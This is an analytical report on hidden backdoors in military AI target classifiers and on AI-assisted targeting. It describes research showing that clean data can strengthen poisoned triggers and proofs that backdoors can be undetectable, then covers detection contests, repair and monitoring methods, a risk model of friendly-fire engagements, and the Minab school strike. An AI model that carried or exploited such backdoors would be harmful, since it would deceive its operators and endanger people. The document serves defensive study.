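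Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that adding clean data can make tampered data more dangerous. They trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on a set with tampered examples, and the trigger produced the wrong label on 9.8 per cent of test digits. When they added clean examples and left the tampered ones unchanged, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. Digits without the trigger almost never received that label. Language models showed the same pattern. The clean examples seem to help the model learn, by contrast, that the trigger matters.

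An army might train a trial model on a contractor's batch, find no backdoor, and then create one by training on that batch mixed with its own clean data. Trial models therefore need to train on the full mixture. The experiments did not include target recognisers, so the size of the effect there is unclear, but an army cannot safely assume that plenty of clean data will dilute a few bad examples.

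### Inspecting a finished model

The final report came out of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, ran from 2020. The programme mainly studied whether a buyer who has only the finished model can tell that someone has tampered with it. IARPA (2024) gives the example of a classifier that separates possible soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker could train it to respond to something that exists naturally but is present only when the attacker wants it to be.

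NIST and its partners trained large collections of models, some with backdoors, and research teams wrote software to detect the backdoored ones. The teams could study a public set, but NIST scored their software on models it kept secret. The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

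Weight analysis was one of the two main methods. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Software computes statistics on them, such as averages and extremes, and a second classifier learns which statistics go with tampering. The method needs no pictures, but it needs a set of similar models that the tester already knows to be clean or tampered with. In several rounds it checked all the models in about ten minutes. Its scores got worse as models grew, probably because a large network can spread the changes thinly over many weights.

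Trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, searches for the smallest change that would make the model give a particular label to clean pictures, and repeats the search for every label. In an untampered model, every label should need a fairly large change. If a small patch is enough for one label, that label may be the attacker's target. The method needs clean pictures, a lot of computing and a good guess about the form of the trigger. It struggles when the trigger is large, varies from picture to picture, or resembles ordinary features. Even so, Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the contests. Its AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 1.00, and in one image round they ranged from 0.61 to 0.93 depending on which team had written the software.

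Five rounds have a score for both methods:

| What the tested models did | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger reconstruction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Found objects in pictures | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Steered an agent through a simple simulated world | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Steered an agent through a randomised version of that world | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Spotted malicious phone apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spotted malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

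Object detection is the closest task to targeting, and even an AUC of 0.93 leaves many errors. If the suspicion scores of clean and tampered models follow bell curves of equal width, then *d′* = √2 × *z*(AUC), with *d′* and *z* as in the identification experiments. A buyer who accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of clean models would then catch about 67 per cent of the tampered object detectors by reconstruction and about 24 per cent by weight analysis. Suppose one supplied model in 100 has a backdoor. Among 10,000 models, reconstruction would flag 67 tampered ones and 495 clean ones, so only about one flagged model in eight would have a backdoor. Tampered models were much more common in TrojAI's collections, where half of one set of 288 street-sign classifiers had backdoors.

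Some of the false alarms would still be useful. TrojAI found that untampered models can learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these much like planted triggers. A buyer needs to know if a patch of mud reliably makes the classifier label a friendly vehicle as hostile, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Why a good score may not carry over

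TrojAI's detectors often did well on the kind of model they were designed for and badly on others. One team's software was good at finding the tampered image classifiers of December 2020 but poor on those of August 2020 and February 2021. Some later entries generalised better, but the final report still describes many as extremely sensitive to details such as how long the model was trained and at what learning rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example from language models, in which a weight check flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a lower learning rate. After a correction for this, the check flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 tampered models.

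A detector may also miss a backdoor that an attacker planted by tampering with very little of the training data. Such a backdoor can still be effective, but its signal may be too weak for the detector to pick out (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*). Conversely, a detector may flag a model that nobody has tampered with, because a class with very distinctive features can look like an attacker's target.

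TrojAI's evaluators also tried existing detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably than the contest rules required. In a question-answering round, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. In a language-model round, four teams had perfect scores on the original models, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did roughly as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop shows that a perfect contest score was a poor predictor of performance on slightly different backdoors.

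Small test collections limit other results too. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses 18 tampered models for each of three kinds of attack, which make a detector mislabel objects, miss them or report objects that aren't there. Even if a method caught all 18 models of one kind, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate would be about 15 per cent. Testing time can also be limited. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a contest that allowed one minute per model, in which the winning team judged 79 per cent of the models correctly.

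Reese and colleagues mention that TrojAI's methods have not revealed a coordinated attack on widely used systems when tried on models in public repositories. This is some reassurance about public models, but not about military models, which their owners do not publish.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better software might close some of these gaps, but it has limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a classifier can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and a backdoor is undetectable if no such test can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing.

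The strength of the result depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, the proof covers any classifier. It assumes the existence of secure digital signatures, the kind of cryptography that lets a computer check who issued a software update. Without the attacker's secret key, a tester could not find, in any feasible time, even one input on which the tampered classifier and the original disagree.

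If the tester can examine the whole model, including its weights and training data, the proof covers only two simple families of network, one that uses random features and one that has a single hidden layer. Here the attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Both proofs rest on mathematical problems that researchers believe, but have not proved, to be hard.

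Later work has studied networks closer to those used in practice. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved a similar result for ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, though their tampering lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 to 8 percentage points. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, studied some deeper networks, but with a different kind of backdoor, which lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. They also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions for testers with full access, which is that someone without the secret could fool the model at least as well as the attacker.

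These proofs show that undetectable backdoors are possible, but not that they are common. They also assume that the attacker controls the training or the finished model. An outsider who slips bad pictures into a dataset has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think such tampering would probably leave detectable traces. Inspection is therefore worth doing to catch tampering by outsiders, but a clean result cannot rule out a backdoor planted by a supplier the buyer has reason to distrust.

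The sensor may also partly protect a weapon from a hidden trigger. The proofs concern small, exact changes to a digital input. A trigger that depends on exact pixel values would probably not work if it were painted on a vehicle and filmed through haze. It could still work in data that reach the model as files, such as images that one unit sends to another.

### Repairing a model and watching its inputs

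If a buyer cannot rely on finding a backdoor, it can try to disable any that might be there. TrojAI added contests in this during 2024 and scored them by "fidelity":

fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before] × [accuracy after ÷ accuracy before]

A repair that cut attack success from 94 to 9.4 per cent and clean accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent would score 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85.

The usual repair is to train the model further on trusted pictures, sometimes after pruning (deleting connections that look suspicious). In selective amnesia, the defender retrains the model on randomly labelled pictures until it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again from a small trusted set. Results vary. Simple pruning scored 0.52 in the image contest, leaving attack success at 24 per cent and reducing accuracy on models that had no backdoor to 51 per cent. Goldwasser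 and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoor can survive ordinary further training, and Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

Software from the research institute SRI did better in the same contest by correcting the network's internal signals as it ran, without changing its weights. It compared the network's activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures. SRI had trained the software on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. Attack success fell to 7 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary pictures was 96 per cent for tampered models and 98 per cent for clean ones. Attack success was higher when the reference pictures came from a different source. The final report gives the method's fidelity as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another.

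A monitor can also reject a suspicious picture instead of correcting the answer. SRI's version made the right choice about 90 per cent of the time. If it wrongly rejected 10 per cent of clean pictures, and one picture in 100,000 carried the trigger, the crew would see about 10,000 false rejections for every correct one. They would soon ignore them, unless the software changed each rejected label to "unknown" and a second sensor took over.

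Other monitors use the way triggers behave. One blends each incoming picture with unrelated pictures. The label of an ordinary picture should change as the blend hides the object, while a trigger tends to keep the label the attacker chose. Another blurs the picture to destroy fine patterns, but this would probably do little against a coloured panel large enough to see at a distance. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed adding random noise to the input. This works if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's change can be, but an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

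In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it or looking inside the model, provided the true labels have suitable mathematical properties. The method is much like working out the answer to one question from the model's answers to other questions that the attacker did not choose. Pictures of vehicles have no obvious structure of this kind, so the result does not yet provide a way to remove backdoors from target recognisers.

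### Tests on military systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models in laboratories. DARPA started a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) because the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". SABER is meant to build a team that finds weaknesses in the Pentagon's own AI systems by attacking them with tampered data and other methods. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in a DARPA article that nobody has a well-developed way to assess systems already in use.

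The public record of SABER seems to consist of plans and contracts so far. The military communications association AFCEA describes a four-month planning stage followed by nine months with four exercises, including repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a contract worth $3.9 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced another contract, worth $4 million over two years, that includes field tests. Published results would be especially useful if they covered the crew and the other sensors, which the laboratory contests left out.

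### Measures that work without detection

Some protections reduce the risk whether or not anyone can find a backdoor. One is a record of where each batch of training data came from, who collected and labelled it, and when. The record should include a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Reese and colleagues explain why this matters for data from the internet. A large dataset may be spread across many websites, and when a web address expires, somebody else can buy it and change the files. A fingerprint from the day of the original check would expose the change, but not data that were already bad on that day.

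Digital signatures can also protect finished models. The supplier signs the file with a secret key, and the weapon's software will not load a file whose signature does not match. This stops an intruder from replacing the model in storage or passing off a tampered copy under a similar name, which researchers have shown to be feasible. It does not protect against a dishonest supplier, or an employee who tampers with the model before the company signs it.

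A second classifier from another supplier covers part of that gap, especially if it uses a different sensor. To make an infrared classifier and a radar classifier agree on a false label, an attacker would have to compromise both suppliers and find a trigger that works on both sensors. The two models must not share a base model or training data. There was a similar benefit in TrojAI, where combinations of detectors from several teams outperformed combinations from one team. The system also needs a rule for when the classifiers disagree, such as holding fire until a person has looked at other evidence.

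Logs help after something has gone wrong. A useful log includes the raw sensor data, the fingerprint of the exact model, each label and its score, the results of other checks, and what the crew did. Logging must also cover periods when no weapon fires, because a backdoor that hides enemy vehicles doesn't cause a shot. Storage is a constraint, since one camera producing 30 one-megabyte pictures a second fills about 108 gigabytes an hour. Armed forces would probably have to keep full logs of every engagement and a sample of everything else.

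With such a log, investigators can look for other pictures that share a suspicious feature, as well as replay a single recording through a clean model. Suppose a recogniser normally gets 2 per cent of pictures wrong but mislabelled all three logged vehicles that carried a certain marking. If ordinary errors were independent, this would happen about eight times in a million. But if the investigators had examined 1,000 such features before settling on the marking, the chance of finding at least one pattern like it would be about 0.8 per cent. The chance would be higher if the three pictures came from the same foggy morning, because the fog could have caused all three errors. A stronger test is to edit the marking out of those recordings, add it to others, and see whether the wrong label follows it.

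Even then, the marking might be a shortcut the model learned without anyone planting it. The training records can help settle this. If one contractor's pictures repeatedly pair the marking with the wrong label, investigators have reason to suspect that contractor. If the marking was simply common on enemy vehicles in the training set, they have probably found an ordinary fault. If the data look normal and new models trained on them ignore the marking, suspicion shifts to the people who trained the original model or handled it afterwards.

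## Calculating how trigger, trust and time combine

No acceptance test can guarantee that a classifier has no hidden trigger, so a force that uses one needs some idea of how much harm a trigger could do. A small model gives a rough answer:

wrongful engagements = *N* × *h* × *a* × *m*

*N* is the number of encounters with friendly forces, and *h* is the chance that the classifier labels a friend hostile. If it does, *a* is the chance that the operator accepts the label, and *m* is the chance that no later check stops the shot once the operator has accepted it. A few of the inputs below come from experiments, and the rest are illustrative.

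### Ten thousand friendly encounters

Suppose a force encounters friends 10,000 times, its operators accept 80 per cent of wrong hostile labels, and a later check stops half of the engagements that follow. If ordinary error leads the classifier to label friends hostile in 0.1 per cent of encounters, it produces 10 wrong labels. Operators accept eight of them, the later check stops four, and four friends come under attack.

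If a trigger appears in 100 of the encounters and works 90 per cent of the time, it adds 90 wrong labels and 36 wrongful engagements. The trigger is present in one encounter in 100, yet it causes nine times as many attacks on friendly forces as ordinary error does.

The comparison depends heavily on the classifier's ordinary error rate. If ordinary error affected 2 per cent of friends instead of 0.1 per cent, it would cause 80 wrongful engagements, and the trigger's 36 would be less than a third of the total. A backdoor therefore changes a classifier's record most when the classifier is otherwise accurate.

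One shootdown from 2003 gives a rough check on the 0.1 per cent. In about 41,000 coalition sorties, the Tornado was the only aircraft that Patriot crews shot down after the computer mislabelled it. If 40 per cent of false labels led to a shootdown, as in the model, Patriot would have mislabelled about one sortie in 16,000, or 0.006 per cent. The true rate per encounter was probably higher, since many sorties must have stayed out of Patriot's range. A single event also allows only a rough estimate of any rate.

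The hardest input to defend is the 100 triggered encounters, because an attacker would struggle to get a trigger onto that many friendly vehicles or aircraft. But an attacker who wants one shootdown needs far fewer. Each triggered encounter has a 36 per cent chance of ending in an attack, so three of them have a 74 per cent chance of producing at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.36)³ ≈ 0.74

The model also uses the same acceptance rate for both kinds of wrong label. Since a trigger can produce a confident label, operators may accept triggered errors more often than ordinary ones, so the 36 may be too low relative to the four.

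### Less time to decide

Experiments provide some values for the acceptance rate. The West Point cadets abandoned roughly one right answer in ten after receiving wrong advice, and at that rate the model's 40 wrongful engagements would fall to five. Holbrook's volunteers, who had no time limit, deferred to the advice about six times in ten, which would result in 30 wrongful engagements.

Those experiments did not include a later check, so the model needs an assumption about how one behaves. A simple assumption is that a correction may arrive at any moment, and that the chance of still having none halves every minute. If *t* is the time in seconds before the shot:

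*m* = 0.5^(*t* ÷ 60)

*Two real cases suggest times to try.* The Vincennes crew had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, according to *Machine Failing*, and the Patriot crew had about one. The ten seconds in the last row of the table is a guess at how long a crew might have against a drone first seen at close range. The acceptance rate in the first row is close to what Holbrook measured, and the other two rates are invented.

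| Time before the shot | Acceptance, *a* | No later check stops it, *m* | Engagements from ordinary error | Engagements from the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 1 minute | 0.8 | 0.50 | 4 | 36 |
| 10 seconds | 0.9 | 0.89 | 8 | 72 |

Wrongful engagements rise about 21-fold from the first row to the last. Higher acceptance accounts for a factor of only 1.5, and the loss of the later check accounts for a factor of 14. Acceptance starts high, so it has little room to grow. In the aircraft experiment, the share of changed answers was only three or four percentage points higher in the rounds with less time, so the table may overstate the rise in acceptance.

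The factor of 14 follows from the halving assumption, which nobody has tested. A force could test it in an exercise by giving a crew a false label and timing how long a correction takes to arrive from outside the crew. The force would probably learn more about its own risk this way than from another laboratory measurement of trust.

The four-minute row is optimistic if the extra time brings no better information, as on the Vincennes.

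### When two checks fail together

Adding a second check seems an obvious remedy. If each check misses 10 per cent of wrong labels and the two are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. Engineers who analyse common-cause failures often use a formula called the beta-factor model to correct this figure. Let *p* be the chance that one check misses a wrong label, and let *β* be the share of those misses that come from a cause defeating both checks at once. Then:

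both checks miss = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first term is the chance of the shared cause, and the second is the chance that each check fails for its own reason. With *p* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.3, the sum is 0.03 + 0.0049, or about 3.5 per cent.

| Share of misses with a common cause, *β* | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 0.3% |
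| 0.9 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Improving each check does not close the gap. With *β* = 0.3, two checks that each miss 1 per cent fail together 30 times as often as they would if they were independent. Almost all of these joint failures come from the shared cause, so the force would do better to remove it than to improve the checks further.

A second operator who sees only the label from the first operator's classifier has nothing that could contradict a wrong label, so *β* must be close to 1. If *β* is 0.9, the second operator reduces the misses from 10 per cent to 9. With a separate radar picture or a list of friendly flights, the same operator would have a much lower *β* and might cut the misses to 3 or 4 per cent.

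Nuclear engineers look for what couples two components, such as a shared design, maintenance crew or environment. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, McCarthy (2013) found a likely coupling in the way ground crews checked IFF. The people who tested an aircraft's codes had presumably also loaded them and would have used the same codes both times, so the test could show that the transponder worked but not that the codes were right. McCarthy recommended that someone with an independent source of codes do the checking.

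A second check can also change how people behave. The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 rested partly on confidence in a backup seal, but the failure of the main seal caused the backup to fail too. Suppose two operators each relax because the other is there, so that each misses 20 per cent of wrong labels instead of 10. With *β* = 0.3, they both miss the same label in 8 per cent of cases, only slightly better than the 10 per cent missed by one careful operator working alone.

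The formula treats the two checks as equally good, and it works only when *p* is small. For two operators who each accept 80 per cent of wrong labels, with *β* = 0.3, it gives a joint rate of 55 per cent. This is lower than the 64 per cent for independent operators, although a shared cause ought to raise the rate. For people who accept most labels, a force would have to measure directly how often the second operator accepts a wrong label that the first has already accepted.

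A backdoor also makes estimates of *β* from past failures unreliable. Two classifiers built on the same pretrained model might make mostly different ordinary errors, so someone might estimate *β* at 0.3 from their records. A trigger for a backdoor in the shared model could still fool both nearly every time, and no one could have predicted this from the records.

### What the model leaves out

An attacker chooses when to use the trigger, but the model treats triggered encounters as random. Suppose half of all encounters leave four minutes to decide and half leave ten seconds. About 38 of the 90 triggered labels would end in an attack if they were split evenly between the two groups, compared with 72 if the attacker saved them all for the ten-second encounters. An attacker could also wait until a crew was tired or had lost its data link.

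One model may run on many weapons. If 100 batteries each have a 1 per cent chance of shooting down a friend in a given month, the expected number of shootdowns is one. If the batteries' errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance that an attacker sets off a trigger at all 100 batteries that month, making each shoot down a friend, the expected number is still one, so a commander who looks only at the average will see no difference. But the chance of ten or more is now one in 100.

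One mistaken picture of the situation can also lead to several shots, as when the Gettysburg fired its second missile, and perhaps in the Kuwaiti shootdowns of 2026. The model counts each encounter separately, so it does not predict such clusters.

These clusters matter because a force reacts to its mistakes, as the Air Force did when it restricted Patriot in 2003. If the trigger's 36 attacks were spread over months, commanders would probably withdraw the classifier after the first few and prevent most of the rest, but if all 36 came within minutes, nobody would have time to withdraw it.

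### Two accounts of why such accidents happen

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) gives a pessimistic account of why safeguards fail, which grew out of the sociologist's work on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Some systems have what Perrow called interactive complexity, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee. In tightly coupled systems, one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with both properties. Extra safeguards may make matters worse because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

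*Machine Failing* describes the dilemma this creates for whoever is in charge. Tight coupling requires central control because small mishaps grow quickly, but complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the system. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had neither kind of control, since it had a minute to decide and no direct link to headquarters.

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues agree that common causes can defeat duplicate safeguards, but deny that this makes accidents inevitable (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Perrow had conceded that some of his ratings might be circular, because they treated a good safety record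 as a sign that a system was simple. Leveson and colleagues also regard coupling as largely a design choice. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines at every level, from the legislature to the weapon, have to keep the system within certain constraints. An accident means that some constraint failed to hold, which can happen without any part breaking. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software interpreted a normal signal from the unfolding legs as proof of landing and shut off the engines, although every component did what its designers specified. The Tornado case is similar in that Patriot's computer correctly applied its criteria to an aircraft that happened to meet them.

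McCarthy, whose thesis Leveson supervised, applied the method to the Tornado shootdown. Many of the thesis's remedies repeat the British inquiry's, but McCarthy assigns them to levels of command, such as the missile criteria to the Patriot battalion and the approach routes to the air operations command. McCarthy adds that the battalion should train crews to judge a track's flight for themselves and overrule the computer, and recommends that the land operations command review its protocol for giving missile units a complete picture of the air. The thesis also notes that letting this battery work without its usual links was a deliberate decision.

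These remedies are sensible, but McCarthy does not rank them. McCarthy also knew how the accident had ended, so the thesis cannot show that the method would have found the same faults beforehand.

*Machine Failing* tests normal-accident theory on the Patriot shootdowns and finds that it fits the F/A-18 case better than the Tornado case. The article traces the false missile in the F/A-18 case to several Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft, which would have been hard to foresee. But testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and nobody had corrected the fault before the Tornado was lost. The article recommends that soldiers try out software during procurement, while its designers can still change it. This is compatible with Leveson's approach, which covers a system's development as well as its use.

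Perrow's remedies were more drastic. The closing passage of his book, quoted on the internet research group CAIDA's page *normal accidents*, calls for society to abandon some technologies, redesign others whatever the short-run cost, and regulate others however imperfectly. It adds that better training alone will not solve the problem. In the model, applying these remedies mostly means reducing *N*, by keeping classifiers away from weapons that must fire quickly among many friendly forces, or by redesigning the weapons to allow more time.

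Leveson would look for a constraint that holds even when the label is wrong, for example that no weapon may fire on a classifier's output alone. A false label would then no longer be enough to cause a shot, which changes the structure of the calculation. The constraint would work even against a backdoor nobody knew about, as long as the other evidence did not come from the same model.

Leveson would also be wary of the calculation itself. As McCarthy summarises the objection, such estimates treat the events leading to an accident as independent, when they often worsen together as a system gradually becomes less safe. In a long campaign, tired crews, faulty IFF and poor communications could raise *a* and *m* at the same time.

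Leveson and Perrow disagree partly about how much time designers can create. Leveson and colleagues point out that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. This is a good rule because the aircraft can go round again, so an unnecessary abort does little harm. Holding fire is just as safe when the supposed enemy is a friendly helicopter that will still be there in ten minutes. It is not safe when the target may be a ballistic missile, because the missile's speed sets the deadline and no designer can extend it. Leveson's constraints therefore look like the better remedy for slow targets, and for fast ones that a second source can identify in time. For other targets, Perrow's advice to restrict or abandon the use is harder to argue against.

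## AI targeting in use and the safeguards around it

American forces now use AI to find and strike targets faster than earlier staffs could, and officials say that people still make every decision to strike. This formally satisfies the constraint that no weapon may fire on a classifier's output alone, but whether it does so in practice depends on how long those people have to decide and whether they look at anything besides the software's output.

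### What the systems produce

The Pentagon's main AI targeting system is Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how people use it. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts review the labels. A user who selects a target can compare the aircraft and weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. A wrong label could therefore go from detection to strike without leaving Maven. Language models help analysts interpret the information in the system, for example by looking for patterns across thousands of detections.

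The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in Iran in the first 38 days of the 2026 war, or about 340 a day. According to CSIS, they struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Officials have published the number of targets struck, but they do not seem to have published how long a person spends on each one.

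Two figures quoted by CSIS allow a rough guess at how much human analysis each target gets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, said that before such software people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Three per cent of 2,000 people's time equals 60 people working only on analysis, so even if Maven did all the collecting, 20 people would have a third as much time to think about each target. Cukor's percentages were probably not meant to be exact, and the software does some of the analysis too. Still, the figures give some reason to doubt CSIS's statement that Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour, and CSIS offers no measurement of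 errors to support it.

Maven has also depended on a single supplier, the AI company Anthropic, for its language models. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to CSIS, the dispute was about contract terms rather than tampering, and Anthropic had refused to drop limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official said afterwards that the department would never again rely on one model. Having several suppliers would reduce the harm one backdoored model could do, as long as the Pentagon checked their models against one another.

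Official and unofficial accounts of Israel's targeting systems conflict. The Gospel recommends targets such as buildings to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 Gaza war, whereas the military had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. Lavender lists people. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong about one in ten of them. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

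If the officers were right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and the 20-second check could not have caught most of those errors. The check used evidence from outside the system, but only to confirm that the target was a man, which is almost no help in determining whether he belonged to an armed group.

Ukraine uses recognition software mostly to find vehicles and guide drones. Its defence ministry has said that one platform, Avengers, detects about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, though the count may include the same vehicle many times. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer, Matviyuk, says that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that Livingstone interviewed said it left the final decision to a person.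 Matviyuk's remark is more persuasive than the companies' statements, because they have an obvious interest in saying this, while a developer has little reason to play down automatic targeting.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit an elementary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed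 war crimes in Iran*). It classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime (Naharnet, 2026, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). This is the best-documented case of a misidentified target getting through a targeting process that uses AI, although it was not friendly fire because the victims were civilians.

The Pentagon has apparently not yet published its inquiry. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress cited in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would withhold it until after 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Most of what follows therefore comes from unnamed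 officials, and several outlets often repeat the same original report.

The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound, but pictures from 2016 show a fence separating the base from the school, which had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A playground and sports markings were visible years before the attack, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

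An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the building several times after that without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late. Central Command officers then drew up the target's coordinates from the outdated data, according to a New York Times account cited by Middle East Eye.

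The old entry fits the definition of an unplanned trigger. Any building whose use changed after its record was last updated would be misidentified, no matter who looked it up. Further reviews add little protection if they all start from the same record.

Two safeguards could have stopped the strike. The target-development software displayed alerts that old intelligence needed rechecking, but three sources told CNN that commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone vetted this target. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said a command had no excuse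 for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career and that he could barely fill the jobs in 2017.

Time pressure at Minab differed from that in the air-defence cases. The school had been there for years and was not going to move, so the only deadline came from the campaign plan. Planners may have wanted the first strikes to land together for surprise, but postponing the strike on one doubtful building would probably have put them at little disadvantage.

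Accounts of AI's role conflict. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a more likely cause than a fault in new technology. In September, however, Bloomberg's sources listed heavy reliance on AI among the failures, along with outdated intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

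All of these accounts could be true. Maven may have recommended the site because the database listed it as a "Revolutionary Guard facility", in which case it passed on an old mistake and people approved the recommendation. If a model had instead labelled a recent picture of the school as military, that would be a different fault. Maven's logs could distinguish the two if they recorded which data it used and what it showed the target's reviewers. None of the published accounts mentions tampering.

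Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official database. More warnings may help only modestly, since commanders reportedly had warnings at Minab and bypassed them. Software that blocked a strike until somebody checked a current picture would be a stronger safeguard.

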